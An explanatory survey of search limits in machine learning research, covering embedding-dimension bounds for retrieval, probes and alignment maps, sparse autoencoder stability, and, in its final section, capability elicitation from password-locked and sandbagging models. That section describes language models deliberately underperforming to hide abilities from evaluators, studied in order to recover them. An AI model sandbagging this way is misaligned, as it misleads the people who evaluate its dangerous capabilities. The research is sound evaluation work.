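If 250 million documents are given random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the chance that a given pair has an inner product outside ±0.15 is at most 2e^(−4096 × 0.15²/2), or about 2 in 10²⁰. There are about 3 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so the chance that even one of them does is below 0.1%. The query for each pair can be the sum of its two vectors, rescaled to length 1. Both documents then score at least 0.65, and every other document scores at most 0.23. So 4,096 dimensions are enough for a query to rank any pair of the 250 million documents first by a wide margin, without any optimisation. By the same argument, about 700 dimensions are enough if the margin can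 be very small.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated how many dimensions the widest possible gap requires. They define the margin as the distance from the threshold to the nearest score on either side, which is at most half the gap. The largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and getting within a constant factor of it takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For a fixed k, squaring the number of documents roughly doubles the dimensions needed.

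Weller and colleagues also added a theorem that takes the margin into account. For a margin m, it requires

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. For 250 million documents, k = 2 and a margin of 0.1, this gives a minimum of 16 dimensions. The fitted curve gave 4,096 for the same collection.

### The same search with another loss

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment, with 20 to 240 documents and 100,000 steps per run. They compared two losses, InfoNCE and the sigmoid loss. InfoNCE, which Weller's team used, converts a query's scores into probabilities and rewards high probability on the relevant documents. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes/no question.

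The number of dimensions needed grew with the number of documents under InfoNCE, much as Weller and colleagues had found, but stayed close to five under the sigmoid loss. Five is the minimum in this test, which is slightly stricter because a single threshold has to separate relevant from irrelevant documents for all queries. Results for k = 3 were similar. The growth that Weller's team extrapolated to 250 million documents therefore came from the optimisation, and changing the loss removed most of it.

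InfoNCE suits this task poorly when a query has two relevant documents. Weller and colleagues add the probabilities of the two documents together, so a query that matches only one of them can still have a loss near zero. The version that Bangachev and colleagues tested penalises correct arrangements in which the two relevant documents have unequal scores. The trigonometric arrangement gives them equal scores, and its loss comes as close as desired to the minimum if the scores are multiplied by a large enough number. The search could adjust that number but still did not find such a solution, just as the algorithm for the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 did not reach solutions that existed.

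Weller and colleagues chose InfoNCE because it beat two other losses in preliminary tests. In their revised paper, they write that concurrent work by members of Bangachev's team, *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025), shows the task can be solved in fewer dimensions. They respond that this result raises further questions about learnability, and add that developers of text-only models almost never use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse in practice.

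### Where real models fail

Weller and colleagues also tested real embedding models on a dataset called LIMIT, and those results do not depend on the extrapolation. LIMIT has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 queries such as "who likes quokkas?", each with two matching profiles. All the matches come from the same 46 profiles, and nearly every pair of them is the answer to some query.

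The best single-vector model returned 19% of the correct answers in its top 100 results, while BM25, a standard keyword method, returned 94%. With all but 46 profiles removed, the best model still placed only 54% of the correct answers in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles and all the queries at once, made no mistakes.

A lack of dimensions does not explain these scores. The models had up to 4,096 dimensions, and the team's own optimisation had handled 46 documents with 12. As a positive control, the team also fine-tuned an embedding model on the test queries themselves, and with only 32 dimensions it placed 98% of the correct answers in its top ten. When they trained it on similar queries about other attributes, that figure never rose above 3%, even with 1,024 dimensions. Short vectors could represent the answers, but training on other examples did not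 teach the model to produce the right vectors for new queries.

The practical warning therefore still holds, but for a different reason. Current single-vector models do badly when queries call for many different combinations of the same documents. GritLM, one of the models tested, scored about 50 points lower on these queries than on queries with fewer combinations. Keyword search, or a second model that rereads the top results, can help. Dimension alone is an absolute limit only when k is more than about half of d, which for a 4,096-dimensional embedding means more than about 2,048 documents per query.

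Longer vectors can still improve real models. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* reports that trained models with more dimensions had larger margins, although those models were also bigger. A larger margin makes retrieval less sensitive to small changes in a document and to rounding.

In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors by training 13 text encoders with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. On tasks similar to the training data, error fell as a power law as the dimension grew, with diminishing returns. On less similar tasks, the results were harder to predict, and some got worse with more dimensions. The power law fitted most models closely, but for the largest model it explained only 53% of the variation on one of the two main test sets.

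These curves show results for one training recipe. Every model used the same learning rate, and all models in a family made the same number of passes through the data, so the recipe may have suited some dimensions better than others. The paper also cites Weller and colleagues as proving that dimension strictly limits the number of possible top-k sets. Without a required margin, that is true only when k is more than about half the dimension.

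### A limit that holds for every optimiser

Proving that a task needs a minimum number of dimensions requires an argument that covers all embeddings. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) gives such an argument for a related task. The data are triplets of the form "item i is closer to j than to k", and accuracy is the share of triplets that the distances between the vectors satisfy. Placing the items at random on a line already gives 50% accuracy.

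For every D of at least 240, there are provably sets of triplets that some embedding in D dimensions satisfies completely, but on which no embedding in fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions does noticeably better than 50%. The fraction depends on how close to 50% the accuracy has to be.

The proof uses random triplets, whose number is proportional to D times the number of items, n. To show that D dimensions are enough, it treats each triplet as an arrow from one distance to a longer one. If the arrows form no loops, the comparisons do not contradict each other and some embedding satisfies them all. The team proved that loops are unlikely when D is small compared with √n, and that D dimensions are then enough.

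Embeddings of n items in d dimensions can fit only about d · n random triplet comparisons, which sets an upper limit on accuracy. When there are many more comparisons than this, every possible embedding must score close to 50%, because the directions of the comparisons are random. The limit therefore holds for any loss function, learning rate or number of steps.

The proof that the triplets can be solved in D dimensions matters as much as the limit, because without it a score of 50% could mean that the comparisons contradict each other. Weller's experiment did not prove that a solution was impossible at the dimensions where the search failed.

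The theorem only shows that such triplets exist, and triplets from real documents may be much easier because they are not random. Arvanitakis and colleagues point to experiments in which randomly removing half of a trained model's dimensions reduced its performance by less than 10%, while removing more than about 90% caused a rapid drop. This is weak evidence of how many dimensions real documents need, because a model trained at the smaller size might do much better than a larger model with dimensions removed.

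*Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds* (2026) proves another limit, which applies to every embedding that uses single vectors to approximate the scores of a system with several vectors per document. A Gemini-based AI system at Google found the proof, and the human team then checked and edited it.

Arvanitakis and colleagues also proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm for finding embeddings can guarantee an accuracy noticeably above 50%, even when an embedding on a line satisfies almost all the triplets and the algorithm is allowed more dimensions. The conjecture is a widely used but unproven assumption about which problems are hard to approximate.

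## Probes, alignment maps and sparse dictionaries

Researchers train small tools on a language model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, to learn how the model reaches its answers. This training is also a limited search, and a tool with too little training or flexibility misses things that the activations contain. A tool that is too flexible can produce a pattern that the model itself does not use.

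### What a successful probe proves

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a frozen model's activations. For example, a part-of-speech probe given the model's vector for "book" in "they book a table" should output "verb".

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Let T be the label and R the activation vector. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to encode the label without any other knowledge, and H(T|R) is the number still needed by someone who knows R and makes the best possible use of it. The difference is the information that R carries about T:

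I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T|R) depends on the true probabilities p(t|r), which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(t|r), and its average cross-entropy loss is

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + E[log₂ (p(T|R) / q(T|R))].

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The probe's loss is therefore at least H(T|R), which gives

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

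Suppose there are eight equally likely labels, so H(T) is 3 bits, and a probe reaches a loss of 1.2 bits. The activations then contain at least 1.8 bits of information about the label. A better probe with a loss of 0.7 bits would raise this lower bound to 2.3 bits, though the information cannot exceed H(T). A probe with a loss of 3 bits establishes nothing, because the true value could still be anywhere from 0 to 3 bits.

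The loss in this formula is an average over all possible data. Training loss cannot replace it, because a flexible probe can memorise even random labels and bring its training loss close to zero. Held-out examples avoid this problem but add sampling error. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits between examples, 1,000 independent held-out examples give a standard error of about 0.05 bits, and a cautious bound is 1.7 bits instead of 1.8.

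### The dispute over flexible probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that a successful probe may have learned the task by itself. They proposed control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears. The model cannot have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and recommended tuning probes to maximise it.

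Pimentel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that researchers should use the best-predicting probe they can find, however complex, because better prediction gives a tighter bound. On this view, learning the task is no different from finding information about it.

The same paper proves an awkward consequence of this argument. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, so if a model gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, its vectors contain exactly as much of that information as the sentence did. The same would be true of an untrained model that kept all sentences distinct. Mutual information therefore measures something about the sentence and hardly anything about what the model has learned.

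Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much linguistic information Google's language model BERT carries compared with word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. Each comparison subtracts one lower bound from another, so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, and a badly trained probe on either side would change it.

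In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how hard it is for a probe to learn labels from a model's activations. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, though only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, and both train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block of labels, and both retrain on everything sent so far. This repeats until all the labels are sent, and the total number of bits is the description length. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code, and memorising earlier labels shortens the code only if it helps predict the next block.

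They applied this to ELMo, an early language model, with a probe known to have low selectivity:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracy on real and random tags differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags had a description length more than five times as long. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still had the shorter description length. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings and found that description length was stable across them, unlike accuracy.

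However, description length depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose one set of activations needs 500 bits at the start and 0.5 bits per label afterwards, while another needs 5,000 bits and then 0.1 bits per label. The first gives a shorter code below 11,250 labels, and the second does above that. In 2020, William Whitney and colleagues proposed instead reporting how many examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss.

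Yilun Xu and colleagues, also in 2020, built the choice of probe into the definition of information. Their usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R),

where V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and H_V(T|R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach. H_V(T) is the lowest loss without access to R. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a linear probe can use none of it until someone decrypts the message. Unlike mutual information, usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next. The distinction resembles the one between vectors that reproduce a text and vectors that help a model answer questions about it.

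A trained probe gives only a lower bound on usable information, because training may miss the best probe in the family. This is a small problem for linear probes. Their cross-entropy loss is convex, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate and enough steps will get as close as desired to the lowest possible training loss. If a linear probe still fails, the likely explanations are too few examples or the lack of a linear relationship. A probe with hidden layers may also fail because training reached a poor local optimum.

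Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the field never settled how complex a probe should be. Linear probes remain common because researchers assume that models represent properties as directions in their activations. Even a good linear probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes.

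### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network works like a proposed algorithm by making the same change in both and comparing the results. One algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the units, adds the tens, and carries a one if the units come to more than 9. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0. Running the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 gives 81. If a language model uses this algorithm, then copying the activations that represent the carry from 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should also change its answer to 81.

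The right part may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activation vector h into new coordinates. They replace some of the coordinates for the base input with those for the source input, convert the result back, and let the model finish its computation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

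The model stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts φ to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. One difficulty with this procedure is that a swap can put the network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

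Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. The map φ can then, in effect, identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the activations to values that make the network output that answer.

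The theorem does not show whether training would find such a map, so the team tested this with maps built from invertible neural networks. In the task, a network receives four short vectors and has to determine whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. Even for a small network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80% in the best of five runs.

They also tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy, although those models could not do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps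 followed the model's own performance more closely.

The same study contains the opposite error. One proposed algorithm copies the first of the four vectors and computes the answer from it. Every type of map scored about 50% on this algorithm, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was still too small, because further tests suggested that the activations encoded the vector. If the theorem's assumptions hold for this network, a perfect map exists and the search failed to find it.

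One remedy is a harder test, such as using different names in the training and test sentences. When the team did this, accuracy on the new names was low, so the map had partly memorised the training names. An ordinary held-out set with familiar names had not revealed this.

Another is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a variable of this kind non-linearly. A small model trained on the board game Othello had seemed to encode the board non-linearly, because linear probes were poor at telling black pieces from white. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes work well when the pieces are labelled "own" and "opponent's" instead. The earlier linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels, and the success of a more flexible probe had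 hidden this.

### Steering a model along a direction it does not use

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations at a given layer to change its behaviour. They can find one by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model produces the desired output. Success is an existence result: it proves that activations at that layer can produce the behaviour. It does not prove that the model normally produces the behaviour by moving its activations in that direction.

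*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can make an unused direction look important. The paper imagines giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Let g be its value, −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and let n be the activation that makes the next verb singular or plural.

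An alignment map can replace g and n with the coordinates c = g + n and d = g − n. Suppose a researcher swaps in c from another sentence and keeps d. Converting back gives

n′ = (c_source − d_base)/2 = n + (g_source − g_base)/2,

if n was the same in both sentences. Changing the subject from "the man" to "the woman" now raises n by 1, which may be enough to produce a plural verb. The model appears to choose the number of the verb by gender, but the connection exists only in the map.

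The team then found such connections in real models. In Pythia-1B, a linear map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the carry in two-digit addition. Earlier work using rotations, the simplest linear maps, had failed to find it, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. A slightly more flexible map found it in two dimensions of the activations at layer 20.

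The map joined two unrelated directions in this plane. One separates sums with a carry from sums without. The other, perpendicular to it, works as a steering vector, since moving the activations along it changes the model's answer by ten. However, the activations for ordinary sums, with or without a carry, all lie in a region where this second direction has no effect on the answer.

Sutter and colleagues also deleted both dimensions and let the model finish its sums:

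| Deleted from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions, average of ten trials | 99.1% |

If the model needed these dimensions to carry digits, accuracy should have fallen much further. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this test alone is not conclusive. But the same kind of map could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition does. In a real case of grammatical agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects was not perpendicular to the one that changed the verb.

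Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions in 2024, in which a swap used directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along ignored directions, so a swap's use of them does not prove the result false. Whichever side is right, deleting the candidate directions tests whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

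### Sparse dictionaries and random seeds

Probes and alignment maps look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It approximates each activation vector h as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the directions dᵢ are the dictionary's features and most of the coefficients zᵢ are zero for any given input. Training minimises

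‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The coefficients cannot be negative. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest coefficients. Researchers then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to legal citations, for example, and another to adverbs of frequency.

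Such a list is most useful if the features belong to the model and not to one training run. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that training was robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a different conclusion with larger dictionaries and the TopK method. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and paired up the features to maximise total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction it adds and the direction that activates it.

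Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of these features had clear descriptions, so a single run misses features that researchers would find interesting.

The loss is not convex, so training can end in many different local optima. How much this matters depends on the type of dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

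| Dictionary of 16,384 features | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficients | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The older method is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Its stability helps explain why early studies found little disagreement. The shares of unstable features are much lower than Paulo and Belrose's figures would suggest, but the two studies used different models and activations, and Gerasimov's team required similarity only in the direction that a feature adds.

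### Whether more training removes the disagreement

Longer training helps up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's, but only 2% of features closely matched the reference's features. After 50 million, 29% did. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would have stopped long before the features stabilised.

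Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two runs will agree if training reaches the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. More optimisation can help training reach the best solution, but if several dictionaries are equally good, even perfect training could return any of them.

Some evidence suggests that the second condition sometimes fails. Unstable features in GPT-2 occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and those dimensions are similar across seeds. The dictionaries seem to cover the same region of the activations but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

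Training also fails to find dictionaries that are more stable, even though they exist. The team pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained them briefly. The resulting dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable features. An ordinary run could in principle have reached such a solution.

Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active.

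A more direct test is whether removing matching features has the same effect on a model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed its partner from another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. The features that pass are therefore more than accidents of one training run, but with pass rates as low as 12%, it is risky to assume this of any particular feature. Li trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, and more data might raise these rates.

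### Random models and random dictionaries

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on transformers with random weights and still got features with plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with a random copy of GPT-2. The activations of a random network still depend on the words in its input, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, so a good description is not evidence that the model learned the feature. Stability across seeds did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random copy. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, the trained model had a large share of stable features, while most of them disappeared in the random copy.

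In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made parts of the dictionary random. One version fixed the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the dictionary. Another kept random values for the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A third trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or higher.

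The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. The probing test predicts a concept from a single feature, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
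| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The restricted dictionaries did surprisingly well. Automatic descriptions of their features scored up to 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that these baselines match fully trained dictionaries, because they take the best baseline separately for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across models and layers.

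The version whose directions stay near their random start is also less random than it sounds. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These dictionaries therefore had plenty of room to learn, so the fixed random directions are the better baseline. Their probing score of 0.69 is still a serious warning about that test, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some will predict almost any concept fairly well.

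The same team tested whether dictionaries find the right features when the true features are known. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent types of dictionary recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

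TopK's success shows that the data were sufficient to identify the features, so the failures must come from the other training methods. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three methods between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show that TopK had found several times as many of the true features as the others.

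## Fine-tuning and prompting to find what a model can do

Probes and dictionaries describe a model's activations, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what it can do. The usual method is to give the model tasks and count the correct answers. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better prompt, a longer answer or some training might raise it.

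For safety, developers often need an upper bound on what a model can do, such as assurance that it cannot help someone make a weapon. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that testing a model on inputs cannot provide this bound, because nobody can try every input.

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show an ability it already has. To test how well it works, several teams have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them.

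### Having an ability and showing it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to representative inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French dictionary is not.

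Under this definition, showing that a model lacks an ability means ruling out every reasonable prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even if the prompt only has to produce one correct answer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can decide this for every model. The proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so it does not show that prompts for ordinary language models are hard to find.

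The same paper proves that prompts of limited length cannot make a fixed model solve every task. For example, a prompt of 1,000 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary carries at most about 17,000 bits. If 20,000 yes/no questions have random answers, then by the counting argument almost certainly no prompt of that length makes the model answer them all correctly. But we can infer little from this limit about dangerous knowledge that is already in the weights, because the prompt only has to bring it out.

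In *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, Sharma (2025) argues that a prompt containing the fine-tuning data can make a model behave almost exactly like its fine-tuned version. The argument assumes unlimited computing resources and a model that can simulate any program. Transformers with suitable weights can do this, but a particular trained model may not be able to.

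Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can succeed where prompting fails. It can still miss abilities the model has. During reinforcement learning, the model may never produce a good answer to reward, and what a model learns from a few demonstrations may not carry over to new problems.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what a model can do, and the team then tried to recover that score without the password. These models are positive controls because the experimenters know the ability is there.

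The tasks were programming, competition maths, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Each MMLU answer is a single letter carrying at most 2 bits, while a worked solution shows the model much more about how to respond.

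The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many answers they trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues write that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

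Correct demonstrations can still fail to bring out a model's ability. In the code-explanation task, the locked model given reference answers as demonstrations still scored far below its score with the password. Demonstrations from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed most of the gap. The locked model had the ability in both cases, so the low score with reference answers came from a failure of the search.

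The team also tried reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether each answer was correct. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked much less well in maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves these problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning could not recover the ability.

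### How reliably the search succeeds

A common measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that the search recovers:

(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

Measuring search power, the probability of success, also requires a definition of success, such as recovering 90% of the gap, and many independent attempts.

In the main experiment of *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues prompted ordinary models to answer incorrectly. Deliberate underperformance like this is called sandbagging. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 4, 8 or 16 correct MMLU answers, and tested the model on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They repeated each training run five times. The table gives mean accuracy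 and the standard deviation between runs.

| Demonstrations | Qwen3-32B, MMLU | Qwen3-32B, ARC | Mistral-24B, MMLU | Mistral-24B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 64 ± 19% | 77 ± 32% | 68 ± 9% | 86 ± 10% |
| 8 | 66 ± 13% | 79 ± 25% | 70 ± 2% | 89 ± 2% |
| 16 | 74 ± 2% | 92 ± 1% | 68 ± 3% | 89 ± 2% |

The average ARC score for Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning on four demonstrations is misleading. A mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 32 fit four runs at about 91% and one at about 19%, which is almost the same as before training. The MMLU figures fit the same pattern, with four runs at about 72% and one at 29%. If so, fine-tuning on four examples recovered nearly all of the ability in four runs and almost none in the fifth. An evaluator who trained only once would then have had roughly a one-in-five chance of concluding that the model was weak.

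The best run is therefore more informative than the average about what the model can do, provided that the evaluator retests it on fresh questions. The budget was also larger than the number of demonstrations suggests, because Niyigaba and colleagues tuned the settings of every method on 400 MMLU questions. An evaluator with only four correct answers could not do that.

One method compares a model's behaviour when prompted to answer honestly and when prompted to sandbag (deliberately underperform). It uses the comparison to choose a few attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) and trains a small number of parameters there. With four demonstrations, it averaged 70% on MMLU for Qwen3-32B, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 16, ordinary fine-tuning scored 74% and this method 71%, so which one did better depended on the number of demonstrations.

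It also depended on how the ability was hidden. The team tested two kinds of modified Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation methods by Hofstätter and colleagues. Both kinds were password-locked, and one was also circuit-broken, which means further training had changed its internal activations whenever the password was absent.

| Mistral model | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning |
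|---|---|---|
| Base, password-locked | 58% | 28% |
| Base, circuit-broken | 27% | 58% |
| Instruct, password-locked | 51% | 18% |
| Instruct, circuit-broken | 28% | 29% |

On the base models, which method worked better depended on the kind of lock. Fine-tuning probably did poorly on password-locked models because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison. Their result seems to contradict that of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose models needed a few hundred demonstrations for multiple-choice questions.

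Hofstätter and colleagues had found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities and that adding a steering vector to the activations did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, showed that steering had failed because of how it was done. They set the activations' component along the steering direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. This recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 99% and 94% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, but only 44% on a third. Using a random direction recovered roughly none of the gap.

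In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state was at −28 on the chosen direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. A researcher who tried only a smaller push would have seen almost no effect and could easily have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

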